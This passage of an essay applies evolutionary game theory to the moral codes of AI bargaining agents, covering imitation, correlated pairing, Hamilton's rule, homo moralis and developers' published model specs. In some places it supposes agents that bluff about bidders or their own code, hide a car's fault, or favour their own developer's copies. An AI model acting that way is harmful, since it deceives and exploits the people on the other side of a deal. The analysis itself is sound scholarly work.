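A developer may succeed because its models are more capable, and its rivals may mistakenly credit its moral code. Suppose there are five developers, one of them partial, and one of the impartial developers has a better model that earns its principals 2 more per deal. The partial developer gets 4, the ordinary impartial ones get 2.25 and the capable one gets 4.25. If every developer copied the best performer, the partial one would return to the impartial code. If the capable developer were the partial one instead, it would lead the others by 3.75, and they would overestimate the advantage of its code, which is only 1.75.

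*Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) proves that mistaking the reason for a rival's success can matter a great deal in theory. The paper gives one firm in Vega Redondo's model a slightly lower fixed cost. That firm can still be the most profitable after it raises or lowers its output a little, so the others copy the change without knowing the true reason for its success. If the possible outputs lie close enough together, then in the long run the industry spends some of its time at each possible output, with all firms producing the same amount. In simulations where firms mostly copied but chose at random 10% or 20% of the time, the hidden advantage raised profits by more than 35%.

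They then tested this on 45 students in groups of three, using the price rule in the example above. Over 60 rounds, the players saw each other's choices and earnings but did not know how the game calculated earnings. In some groups, one player secretly received a bonus of 50 each round. The bonus made no significant difference. Average output was 34.1 without it and 34.7 with it, and the most common choice was 40 in both cases. Profits were about 40% below what firms would earn at the point where none could gain by changing its output alone.

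The gap between AI models may be larger. In Anthropic's Project Deal, prices depended more on the model than on instructions to bargain hard, so a rival that saw only the prices could easily mistake a model's skill for hard bargaining. A large developer can avoid this mistake by running one model under two codes and comparing the results, but it would then be learning from its own trials rather than from a rival.

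To copy a rival's code, a developer also has to know what that code is. When OpenAI published the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, it warned that the public text might omit details and that its models in use did not yet fully reflect it. Anthropic publishes its constitution in full and has given up copyright in it, so competitors may lawfully copy all of it. But Anthropic also says that Claude might not always behave as the document intends, and that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. Competitors can therefore copy the text exactly and still end up with agents that behave differently. A developer could also make its agents more partial without changing its published code, and competitors would learn of the change only from the agents' behaviour.

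Unlike the animals in Maynard Smith's contests, developers can also look ahead. Even a little memory makes a difference in the quantity game. In *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, Alós-Ferrer (2001) showed that when imitators remember at least one earlier round, a range of outputs can persist, from the one at which no firm gains by changing alone up to the competitive one. A firm that earned 900 last round and 899 this round has a reason to return to its earlier output, even if it is now ahead of its rivals. Memory would also help the four frank developers, since each can remember getting 4. It helps much less in the two-code example, because the highest payoff anybody remembers there is the 4 that went to the partial agent.

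Longer experience can change how people compete. Friedman and colleagues had pairs and trios of players choose outputs for 1,200 four-second rounds in a game with a similar trap. For about 50 rounds the players competed as hard as in earlier experiments. Then output gradually fell until the pairs had almost reached the best joint outcome and the trios had moved much of the way toward it. The players had largely stopped copying the most profitable rival. Instead they matched each other's quantities, so when one player raised output, the others soon did too. They also continued any change that had raised their own profit and reversed any that had lowered it. They never learned which output was the most profitable reply to the others' outputs.

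Zheng and colleagues report something similar from simulations in which players learn from the results of their own choices. Two such players come to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if they value past experience and take a long view, but end up defecting if they are short-sighted or ignore experience.

A few AI developers who deal with each other for years might likewise learn to keep an impartial code. Their small number increases the reward for partiality, but it would also make it easier for them to watch each other. I would not rely heavily on this, because what the players learned to do in the laboratory would, outside it, be a cartel that overcharged its customers. Developers who had learned to restrain themselves together could use that skill to keep an impartial code or to form a cartel. Foresight is also not enough if a developer thinks its own choice will not affect the others.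 Being partial still gets it 1 more whatever they do, so it has as much reason to switch if it foresees the collapse as if it does not. Competitive pressure can also make developers more short-sighted. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), players in an AI race game took more risks once a rival had done so.

### Loyalty and third parties in the published codes

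OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human values well enough to judge situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first of these the foundation. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

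The sale affects the car buyer, so these values give an agent reason not to hide the gearbox fault. They do not by themselves settle how much his interests count against the seller's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A sale in which the seller would rather not mention a fault is probably a difficult case.

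OpenAI also separates its own aims from those of its models. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it wants its models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue this goal autonomously. This is close to the distinction between an impartially justified code and one like Godwin's. Whether the Model Spec is impartially justified then depends on whether OpenAI chooses the rules well, and the company's goals for the Spec include protecting its own licence to operate.

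The Decoder reports that Anthropic's constitution names the company itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the users as Claude's principals. Its rule on negotiations applies to the car sale more directly than the other developer's text does, and describes roughly what an impartial agent does in the two-code example. Since Anthropic is one of the principals, a more partial version of the constitution could favour either the customer or Anthropic, and customers would reward only a version that favoured them.

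Developers have also written down what they may do if rivals are less careful. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause covered dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, not how agents bargain.

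Such a clause lets a developer loosen its rules as soon as a rival's conduct has made the developer's own restraint less useful, even if the rival has gained nothing, whereas a developer that copies success loosens its rules because a rival has gained by loosening its own. The clause resembles Parfit's proviso that each person should refrain from favouring his own if enough others refrain too. It can deter a rival from loosening its rules if the rival expects to lose its advantage quickly. But if every developer had an unconditional clause, one careless company, or a mistaken report about it, could release all the others from their rules. OpenAI's conditions were meant to make that less likely, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

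### Hendrycks's argument that competition favours fewer constraints

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition may gradually select against constraints on AI systems. As Ao and Wu summarise his reasoning, a less constrained system can behave responsibly whenever that is useful and can also take profitable actions that a constrained system cannot, so it does at least as well in every situation and better in some. If developers and customers favour the systems that do better, constraints that limit harm will tend to disappear, even if nobody wants them to.

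The argument doesn't require bad intentions, which gives it much of its force, and the partial agent in the two-code example fits it exactly. But it describes a tendency, and each step depends on conditions that may not hold. The forgone actions must be worth something, and there was little sign in Project Deal that hard bargaining was. Developers must be able to trace a rival's success to its looser rules. They must also respond by loosening their own rules, whereas the players in the long quantity experiment eventually responded to ruinous competition by restraining themselves.

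Ao and Wu argue that a constraint can change what other people do as well as remove options. In their model, people choose between a "moral" AI that can only cooperate and an unconstrained one, then play a Prisoner's Dilemma through the AI they chose. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who like mutual cooperation but defect if they expect defection. Players can't see which type the other person is, but they can see which AI that person chose. Choosing the moral AI therefore commits a person to cooperating, and a conditional cooperator who sees that choice will cooperate in return.

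Suppose the payoffs are those of the two-code example, except that conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 5 instead of 3. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. The moral AI is worth adopting for them once they make up more than a fifth, since 5 × 0.2 equals the 1 they would get from mutual defection. Between a fifth and a half, the constraint produces cooperation that would not otherwise occur. Having fewer options is an advantage here because an unconstrained agent cannot make the same promise.

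But the selfish can also see the constraint, and they defect against it and take the payoff of 4. They earn more than the conditional cooperators, so their share grows until too few conditional cooperators remain for the moral AI to be worth using. Ao and Wu call the moral AI self-liquidating. Hendrycks predicts a similar result, but here the constraint fails for nearly the opposite reason. It was valuable from the start, and it lost its users because it exposed them to exploitation.

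If people can refuse to deal after seeing the other side's AI, the model has an equilibrium in which everybody, selfish people included, uses the moral AI and turns away anybody who does not. Selfish people and conditional cooperators then earn the same, and selection against the cooperators stops. In other equilibria the selfish still do better, so the right to refuse does not guarantee this outcome. Using that right also requires an agent to know what kind of code the other side's agent follows. Ao and Wu point to a standard called Agent2Agent, under which an agent must make available a card with its identity, provider and capabilities. The card does not certify how the agent will behave, and an agent that bluffs about rival bidders would presumably be willing to bluff about its code.

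## Skyrms on codes that mostly meet themselves

The right to refuse a deal can protect impartial agents because it changes whom they deal with. In the two-code example, the calculation that the impartial code loses assumes that agents meet at random. Skyrms has argued since the 1990s that this is a special assumption, and often a false one. Animals live near their relatives, and traders go back to people they trust. If agents meet others with the same code often enough, a code that loses under random pairing can win.

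### Counting partners by type

Under random pairing, a code's average payoff is the sum of its payoffs against each type of partner, each weighted by that type's share of the population. Under any other pairing, the weights are the chances of meeting each type given one's own code. Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, noticed that philosophers already had a formula for this second case. It corresponds to Richard Jeffrey's theory of rational choice, in which you weigh the results of an act by how likely each state of the world is given that you perform the act. Random pairing corresponds to Leonard Savage's theory, in which you weigh the results by how likely each state is, regardless of the act.

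Jeffrey's theory is controversial as advice, because an act can be a sign of something it does not cause. If one gene caused both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, smoking would be a sign of cancer but wouldn't cause it. That objection doesn't apply to the evolutionary use of the formula, because average payoffs depend on who met whom, whatever the reason. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, quotes the biologist William Hamilton's point that it makes no difference whether altruists end up together because they are related, because they recognise each other, or because the same gene also affects where they settle.

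The objection still partly applies to developers, since they do choose their codes. An impartial developer may do well because its customers mostly deal with honest people. A rival that copied the code but served a less honest market would not get the same partners, and would do worse than it expected.

The 1994 paper shows that correlation can lead selection to favour a strictly dominated strategy, so the theorem that such strategies die out holds only for random pairing. The other main result is that under perfect correlation, where every agent meets only its own kind, a strategy that does better against itself than any other does against itself must take over. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, first published in 1996, Skyrms (2014) turns this into Darwin's categorical imperative, a counterpart to Kant's: act so that, if others act likewise, fitness is maximised.

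This principle describes which strategies survive, so unlike Kant's, it holds even if nobody follows it for its own sake or has heard of it. In the two-code example it favours the impartial code, and the comparison is the one a rule consequentialist makes between the results of everyone accepting each code. Under perfect correlation, then, the best code would also be the one that lasts, but only if the payoffs cover everyone the code affects. A car buyer who bargains in person, for example, gains nothing from the agents meeting their own kind.

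### The threshold of one third

Real correlation is seldom perfect. Let r be the added chance of meeting one's own kind: with probability r an agent is paired with a follower of its own code, and otherwise with a random member of the population, of which a share p is impartial. An impartial agent then meets an impartial partner with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a partial agent does so with probability (1 − r)p. Their average payoffs are:

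- impartial: 3[r + (1 − r)p]
- partial: 4(1 − r)p + [1 − (1 − r)p] = 1 + 3(1 − r)p

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 3r − 1. The impartial code does better exactly when r is greater than 1/3, whatever share of the population it has. If half the agents are impartial, the payoffs are:

| r | Payoff to impartial agents | Payoff to partial agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
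| 1/3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

This is Hamilton's rule, published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. Helping spreads when r × benefit > cost, where r is the degree of relatedness. Skyrms derives the rule from pairing alone. He starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator always bears a fixed cost and gives its partner a fixed benefit. Under random pairing, cooperators do worse than defectors by the cost. Under correlated pairing, they do better than defectors when r × benefit > cost, where r is now the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the chance that a defector does. In the two-code example the cost is 1 and the benefit is 3, so the condition is 3r > 1.

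Since p drops out, neither code has an invasion barrier. Above the threshold, a few impartial agents can take over a partial population, and below it a few partial agents can take over an impartial one. The replicator equation becomes dp/dt = (3r − 1)p(1 − p). With r at 0.5, the impartial code takes about 9 units of time to grow from 1% to 50%. With r at 0.3, it still declines, but ten times more slowly than under random pairing.

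The simple threshold holds only if the benefit is the same whoever receives it. In the Stag Hunt version of the car sale, frankness helps only if the other agent is frank too, so whether it does better depends on the share of frank agents as well as on r. A few frank agents can invade a guarded population only if r is above three quarters. But a lower r still helps protect a frank population. Its invasion barrier, the share of guarded agents it can withstand, rises from one quarter when r is 0 to one half when r is 0.5.

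Correlation between partners is not equivalent to each agent caring about its partner's payoff to degree r, though Hamilton's wording in 1971 invites that reading. Skyrms shows the difference with clones playing a game in which two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a defector gets 7 from a cooperator, who is left with 1. Clones meet only clones, so cooperators always get 3, defectors always get 2, and cooperation wins. Adding the partner's payoff to each player's own would wrongly predict a mixture of cooperators and defectors, because each player would score 8 in a mixed pair, compared with 6 when both cooperate and 4 when both defect. The difference matters in the theorem that Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull later proved about the preferences that survive selection.

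### Where correlation comes from, and how it fails

Kinship is the original case. If a gene for cooperation is rare, a carrier's sibling has about an even chance of carrying it too, so r is about one half. That would be enough for the impartial code. In Hamilton's example, where the benefit is only twice the cost, siblings exactly break even.

Living near one another can have the same effect as kinship. Cooperators in the middle of a cluster deal only with other cooperators and do very well. Skyrms reports that in the Stag Hunt, cooperation spreads robustly when agents copy from a wider area than they deal with, because hunters outside the cluster then notice how well those inside are doing. Dealing widely and copying narrowly instead favours spite, which means hurting oneself to hurt others more. One strain of *E. coli* slows its own growth to make a poison that kills other strains. In a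 well-stirred beaker, a few poisoners can't do enough damage to make up for their slower growth, but in a petri dish, where they fight only their neighbours, a clump of them can take over.

Neighbours may also compete, and this can cancel the gain from cooperating. Harms and Skyrms cite a 1992 result of this kind, in which the relatives an animal helps are also its rivals for local resources. Something similar happens to developers whose customers can easily move between them, because an impartial agent that treats a rival's customer well makes the rival look good too.

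Small populations produce negative correlation even if pairing is random, because nobody meets himself. In Skyrms's example of two cooperators and two defectors, each has a two-thirds chance of meeting the other type. This explains the extra reward for partiality in a market of a few developers whose agents deal only with rivals' agents. With N developers, r is −1/(N − 1), and putting this into 3r − 1 gives the partial developer a lead of (N + 2)/(N − 1). With only two developers, r is −1, and shirking would beat rowing even for the two fishermen who each want to row home, because a lone shirker gets 2 while the man who rows him home gets 1.

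Signals let cooperators find each other without living side by side. The economist Arthur Robson proposed in 1990 that a few cooperators could use a "secret handshake", cooperating with anyone who gives the signal and defecting against everyone else. They do as well against the existing population as its own members do, and better with each other. In the Stag Hunt, this is enough to establish lasting cooperation, because once everybody hunts stag, doing so remains the best reply even if the signal stops working.

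In the two-code example, a partial agent that learns the handshake gets 4 from each impartial agent it fools. Agents that give the signal then play the original Prisoner's Dilemma with random pairing, and the fakers always average 1 more than the impartial agents. So the impartial code needs a signal that stays hard to fake, and the payoff from faking rises as the code spreads.

The same asymmetry affects partner choice. Harms and Skyrms observe that hare hunters do not care whom they meet, so stag hunters can pair with each other without interference. But defectors in a Prisoner's Dilemma want cooperative partners just as much as cooperators do. Impartial agents could still raise r by recognising partial ones and turning them away. Repeated dealings help with this, and Skyrms counts them as another source of correlation, because a reciprocating agent soon stops cooperating with defectors.

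### Dividing a dollar

Moral codes also tell people how to share gains. Skyrms studies this with a game in which two players each demand a share of a dollar without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to a dollar or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. In the car sale, if the buyer would pay up to $15,000 and the seller would accept as little as $12,000, they have $3,000 to share. Two agents that each hold out for two thirds of it will not make a deal.

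Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly a dollar is a Nash equilibrium, so the theory of rational choice doesn't single out the equal split. Yet people in laboratories often ask for half, as Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, note in a review of Skyrms's book. His explanation uses a population with three strategies:

| | Other asks 1/3 | Other asks 1/2 | Other asks 2/3 |
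|---|---|---|---|
| **Modest: asks 1/3** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Fair: asks 1/2** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Greedy: asks 2/3** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

If nearly everybody is fair, anyone who asks for more gets nothing and anyone who asks for less gets less, so fairness is evolutionarily stable. Under random pairing, any population that is more than 70% fair becomes entirely fair. But there is a second stable outcome, in which half the population is greedy and half is modest. The greedy get two thirds of a dollar half the time and the modest get one third every time, so both average a third. A fair newcomer averages only a quarter, because it gets nothing when paired with the greedy half. Fairness therefore can't spread, and the population keeps wasting a third of all the money. More starting points lead to fairness than to this outcome, but many still lead to it.

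A little correlation removes it. If everyone has the same r as before, then in any greedy–modest mixture where both types do equally well, the greedy meet modest partners half the time. A fair newcomer also meets modest partners half the time, and it meets its own kind with probability r, so it averages ½(½ + r). When r is more than one sixth, this is more than the third that the other two types average. Skyrms used r = 0.2, where the newcomer averages 0.35 and every population that starts with all three types ends up fair.

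When players on a grid bargain with their neighbours and copy whichever neighbour does best, islands of fair players form and quickly spread. Skyrms also found that if players can send costless signals with no initial meaning, far fewer starting populations end up in the trap, though the correlations the signals produce fade. Signals can also do harm. In a model by Axtell, Epstein and Young, players carry one of two visible tags and may base their demands on the other player's tag. In one outcome, players with the same tag share equally, but when the tags differ, players with one tag always take two thirds and players with the other accept one third.

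### How much depends on the choice of model

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, asked why all three types should be more likely to meet their own kind. Only fair players gain by it. Modest players get their third from anyone, and greedy players get nothing from each other, so they have reason to stay apart. Skyrms had pointed to the way relatives cluster, but he also wanted his account to cover cultural evolution. There, people can look around and change their demands, and a sensible person among modest people would become greedy.

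They first reproduced Skyrms's results in a simulation that paired off players one at a time. Then they gave only the fair players a correlation of 0.2, and the trap came back, because a fair newcomer to the half-greedy population now averages 0.30, less than the third that everybody else gets. When greedy players also avoided each other to the same degree, the set of starting points that led to the trap grew by about 67%. It grew by another 13% when being choosy about partners lowered a player's payoff.

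In *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, Skyrms replied that his correlated bargaining model is structurally stable, meaning that any small enough change in its equations does not change its overall behavior. His bargaining model with random pairing is not structurally stable. He also showed that several of his results hold for a wide class of dynamics in which better strategies become more common, and pointed out that he had claimed only that the model was perhaps "the beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice".

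This settles less than it seems to, because structural stability concerns small changes, and moving greedy players from a correlation of 0.2 to one of −0.2 is a large one. Skyrms himself says that how seriously to take large changes depends on how plausible they are. So the dispute depends on where the correlation comes from. If it comes from location, greedy players can't easily avoid each other, and Skyrms's position is strong. In 2000, J. McKenzie Alexander responded to the challenge with a model of this kind, in which players bargain with their neighbours and tend strongly towards the equal split. If players choose their partners instead, D'Arms and colleagues have the stronger argument.

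The philosopher Philip Kitcher doubted that the game resembled anything in human prehistory. In *Games Social Animals Play*, Kitcher (1999) says that two animals that found a fruit tree were rarely equals, and the stronger could usually take what it wanted. If their demands were too high, nobody would take the fruit away. Animals that could choose partners would also look for strong but undemanding ones, so a weak animal might do best by accepting poor terms, because others would then pick it more often. Even if selection did lead everyone to ask for half, that would not explain why we resent people who ask for more.

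Skyrms replied in *Reply to critics* (1999) that the bargaining game applies very widely to social exchange and is at least as important for a theory of the social contract as the Prisoner's Dilemma. He has a good case for commercial agents, because if they can't agree, they lose the sale without a referee having to step in. Kitcher's point about unequal strength applies to them much better than the worry about a referee does. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the stronger model got better prices. An agent that always settles for a third might well please everyone it deals with but not its own principal.

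### Agents that share a code

Every copy of a model from one developer follows roughly the same code, which looks like an extreme form of kinship. Whether this raises r depends on how often the copies meet each other. With five developers of equal size and agents that meet at random, a fifth of an agent's meetings are with its own copies, and r is 0. For r to exceed 1/3, copies would have to make up more than 47% of each agent's meetings. This threshold is 67% with two developers and approaches a third as the number of developers grows.

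A marketplace that used one developer's model for both buyers and sellers would go well beyond this. But if sellers of used cars mostly hired agents from one developer and buyers mostly hired them from another, copies would hardly ever meet, and r would be negative.

A large developer has a reason to stay impartial that doesn't depend on r. Suppose agents meet at random and a developer with market share m switches its agents from impartial to partial. Its customers gain 1 per meeting from their own agents' partiality and lose 3 whenever the other agent is a copy. The net change is 1 − 3m, so the switch makes them worse off if the developer has more than a third of the market. At half the market, their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5. But the average for its impartial rivals' customers falls to 1.5, so a rival that copies whichever developer's customers do best would still copy the switch.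 A developer that compared its results with last year's would switch back.

Shared codes are also less uniform than shared genes. Businesses that build on a model add their own instructions, so one may tell its agent to bargain hard while another tells its agent to be generous. The more room a developer leaves for such instructions, the harder it is to predict a copy's conduct from the model it came from.

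A more serious worry about relying on copies is that an agent that can recognise its own developer's agents could be impartial to them and partial to everybody else. Such a clannish code invades an impartial population, because it gets 4 from impartial agents and 3 from its own copies. Once common, it is hard to dislodge, because its followers get 3 from each other, while a lone impartial agent gets 0 and a lone partial one gets 1. If five equally large developers all had clannish codes, their agents would average 1.4 under random meetings, which is not much better than the 1 they would get under universal partiality and less than half the 3 they would get under the impartial code.

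Proving who made an agent is much easier than proving how it will behave. A developer can sign its agents' messages with a cryptographic signature that no rival can forge. So the correlation that is easiest to create among AI agents would favour loyalty to a brand. An impartial code would benefit only if agents sorted their partners by conduct, using audits, records of past deals or tests that a more partial developer could not pass.

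## How much partiality survives selection

The codes compared so far have been either impartial or partial, but a developer can also write one that is only slightly more partial than its rivals' codes. Suppose an agent maximises its own principal's gain plus *w* times the other principal's gain. If *w* is 0, the agent counts only its own side's gain; if *w* is 1, it counts both sides equally; and if *w* is negative, it is spiteful. For the reasons Goodin gives, an impartially justified code need not have a weight of 1, but its weight would presumably be well above 0.

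In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari began the indirect evolutionary approach, which helps show how large a weight can last. In this approach, a code gives an agent a goal, and the agent does whatever best serves that goal, given what it expects others to do. Both agents' choices determine how much each principal gains, and codes spread according to those material gains, whatever goals the codes set. An agent that cares somewhat about the buyer could therefore earn more for the seller than one that cares only about the seller, if buyers' agents treat it better as a result. This approach is closer to what AI developers do than a model in which the code fixes each move, because developers often write down aims and leave the moves to the agent.

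In the two-code example, being impartial costs an agent's own side 1 and gives the other side 3. An agent is therefore impartial if its weight is above one third and partial if it is below, and small differences in weight usually change nothing. A game with graded choices reveals more. Each agent chooses a number x, and its principal gains

x(m + kx′ − x),

where x′ is the other agent's choice, m is a positive constant, and k, between −1 and 1, determines how much each side's choice helps or harms the other. If k is −1 and m is 120, this is the earlier quantity game with two firms instead of three, each selling x units at a price of 120 minus total output. If k is positive, each side's effort makes the other's more productive, as when two agents both prepare the paperwork for a sale.

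An agent with weight w maximises x(m + kx′ − x) + wx′(m + kx − x′). Its best x satisfies m + k(1 + w)x′ − 2x = 0, so two agents with the same weight both choose x = m/(2 − k(1 + w)). When both firms have weight 0, each produces 40 units and makes a profit of 1,600. When both have weight 1, each produces 30 units and makes 1,800.

### When codes are hidden

Suppose agents know how common each code is but not which one the other side's agent follows. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, let goals of almost any kind compete under this condition. One family of goals stood out, those of agents that maximise

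(1 − w) u(x, x′) + w u(x, x),

where u is the material payoff. The first part is what the agent's side gains, given the other agent's actual choice x′. The second is what it would gain if the other agent also chose x. This resembles Kant's demand that you act only on a maxim that you could will to be a universal law. Alger and Weibull call such an agent *homo moralis*, and w its degree of morality.

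They prove that the stable degree of morality equals the degree of assortment, which is the r of Skyrms's models when newcomers are rare. When a few newcomers choose y among agents that all choose x, each newcomer meets its own kind with probability r, so it earns (1 − r) u(y, x) + r u(y, y) on average. Agents with w = r already choose whatever maximises that expression, so no newcomer can do better, and if there is only one best choice, a newcomer that acts differently does worse. If the established agents choose anything else, some newcomer can do better.

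Under random pairing r is 0, so the theorem predicts no morality, and the two firms make 40 units each, as if neither cared about the other. With r at 0.2, each makes 37.5 units and earns about 1,688. In the two-code example, a *homo moralis* is impartial when w is above one third. The theorem sets w equal to r, so it gives the same threshold as Skyrms's method.

*Evolution and Kantian morality* (Alger and Weibull, 2016) extended the result to groups of any size. Each agent weighs what would happen if none, one, two or more of the others acted as it does. The stable weight on each case equals the chance that a rare newcomer's group contains that many others of its kind. Suppose a buyer, a seller and a lender meet, and one of them is a newcomer. If the chance is 70% that neither of the others shares its code, 20% that one does and 10% that both do, the stable weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.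 In a correction, Alger and Weibull (2022) reported a gap in their proof that other goals are unstable, and gave a new proof under a stronger assumption. The proof that the right degree of morality is stable still stands.

The theory fits some behaviour in laboratories. In an experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, about half of the subjects gave up 25 of their 400 so that somebody else would get 750 instead of 400. Alger and Weibull calculate that a degree of morality of 0.15 would produce a gift of about 27, if the value of money rises with its logarithm. But subjects in such experiments are usually strangers paired at random, and for random pairs the theorem predicts no morality. It can explain their generosity only if they bring habits from dealings in which people of the same type meet more often than by chance. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) make a related objection in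 *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*. They argue that human morality extends to people with whom we have no special connection, and that humans are better than other animals at working out each other's preferences, so the assumption that codes are hidden is an odd starting point for explaining human morality in particular.

They also found two problems in the mathematics. The minor one is that a newcomer that randomises between two nearby choices can earn 3.7512 in a game where the universalising agents earn 3.75, which the theorem rules out. Limiting which goals newcomers may have repairs the proof.

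The other problem arises when the established agents have to randomise. Suppose both sides' agents can look into the car's history, and only the more thorough search counts. In one such game, each side earns 4 times the larger of the two efforts, minus the square of its own effort. With r at one half, agents with the theorem's degree of morality spread their efforts evenly between 1 and 2 and earn 4.33 on average. A newcomer that chooses 0.5 half the time and 2.5 the other half earns 4.75, so it can invade. Ordinary altruists, who put a weight of one half on the other side's gain, spread their efforts between 0 and 3 and earn 5.

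The universalising agents do worse here because they imagine both sides making the same effort, which would waste one of the two searches. Altruists recognise that the best outcome requires different efforts. The same thing happens to Skyrms's clones, among whom a lone defector gets 7 and its partner 1. If clones must either always cooperate or always defect, cooperation is best and earns them 3 each. But they average 3⅓ if each independently cooperates two thirds of the time, which is how two agents would play if each valued the other's payoff as much as its own.

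A universalising agent can avoid the mistake by asking which *probability* would be best if both sides adopted it. Akdeniz and colleagues show that whenever a population of such agents is in equilibrium, altruists with weight r could be in the same equilibrium. The dispute is therefore mostly about the form of a stable moral goal. On either view its strength is r, so very little impartiality survives where codes are hidden and agents meet at random.

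### When codes are visible

An agent's code can also affect how others treat it, if they can see it. Suppose an agent's weight is w and the other's is w′, and the agent's developer raises w a little. The agent then changes x, and the other agent, which expects this, changes x′ by k(1 + w′)/2 for each unit by which x changes. This alters the material gain of the agent's own principal in two ways:

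- The change in x has an effect of m + kx′ − 2x per unit. Since the agent was already choosing the best x for its weight, this equals −wkx′.
- The other agent's response has an effect of kx for each unit by which x′ changes, or kx · k(1 + w′)/2 per unit of x.

At a stable weight the two effects cancel out. If both agents have the same weight and so make the same choice, this means w = k(1 + w)/2, and therefore

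w = k/(2 − k).

The table gives payoffs as multiples of m².

| k | Stable weight | Payoff if both have weight 0 | Payoff at the stable weight | Payoff if both have weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1/3 | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| −1/2 | −1/5 | 0.160 | 0.156 | 0.167 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.444 | 0.469 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.826 | 1.994 | 2.500 |

When k is positive, some concern for the other side survives, and both sides do better than they would under self-interest. When k is negative, spite survives and both do worse. At k = −1, each side earns 3m²/32, compared with m²/9 under self-interest and m²/8 under full impartiality. The stable weight approaches 1 as k does, but never reaches it.

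Full impartiality fails because others can take advantage of it. Suppose two firms both have a weight of 1, and one switches to 0. The impartial firm cares only about joint profit, which depends on total output and not on who produces it. When it sees that its rival will make 60 units, the total that maximizes joint profit, it makes none. The self-interested firm earns 3,600 and the impartial one nothing, although each earned 1,800 before. Spite is profitable because a firm that visibly enjoys its rival's losses will produce a lot, so the rival does best to produce less.

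Helmut Bester and Werner Güth introduced this model in 1998 to explain altruism, and Alex Possajennikov extended it in 2000 to cover spite. Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and others had developed a similar idea in the 1980s in their work on strategic delegation. An owner can gain by paying a manager for sales as well as profit, because a rival that knows about the contract expects high output and cuts its own. When both owners do this, both earn less than if neither had. A developer that publishes its agent's code is in the owner's position, and whether it gains from a generous code or a hard one depends on how the other side will respond.

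The spite that evolves between the two firms hurts only them, though. As with three firms, customers gain more from the extra output than the firms lose, so under a code that also counted customers, the spiteful outcome would be better than the one in which the firms are kind to each other.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, argue that results like k/(2 − k) depend on which codes may compete. The model admits only agents that respond to the other side's code and then maximise a weighted sum. Two firms with weights of −1/3 make 45 units and earn 1,350 each. A newcomer that always makes 45 units also earns 1,350 against them, so it is neutral and can spread by chance. A newcomer could also use Robson's secret handshake, making 45 units against the established firms but 30 against its own kind. It would earn 1,800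 in meetings with its own kind, which would let it invade. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in 2007 that when goals of every kind can compete and everybody can see them, only efficient outcomes survive. A visible code can therefore last only if its followers do as well as possible with each other, but they needn't be generous to everyone else.

DiGiovanni and colleagues think the older results can still hold if complexity is penalized. A fixed action takes less thought than working out a reply to somebody else's goals, so in a single game the penalty makes the plain self-interested action (40 units for the two firms) the only stable strategy. But an agent that plays many different games would need a separate fixed action for each. In their simulations, when the penalty for each game-specific rule is large enough, the population settles on agents with one general goal that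 includes concern for others or spite. A general-purpose AI agent, which may deal with a landlord one day and a car buyer the next, is probably closer to the case with many games. The sign and size of the weight that evolves then depend on the mix of games, so the same code might become kinder or more hostile as its developer finds new uses for it.

A population may not settle on one weight. Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, study the weight that people place on others' payoffs when they contribute to a shared good. In evolutionary branching, a population first moves towards one weight and then splits into coexisting types with different weights.

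A code can also set a different weight for each partner. *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions* (Alger and Lehmann, 2023) compares three situations for agents that mix self-interest with the universal test. When codes are hidden, the weight on the universal test tends towards the degree of relatedness between partners, as in the earlier theorem. When codes are visible and each agent applies one weight to everybody, the result depends on the game and on how the population lives and moves. When the weight can vary with the partner's type, agents evolve a milder form of the clannish code, in which they are fully Kantian towards their own type and treat other types with the weight that would be stable if everybody met at random.

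### Agents that ask what would happen if everyone did the same

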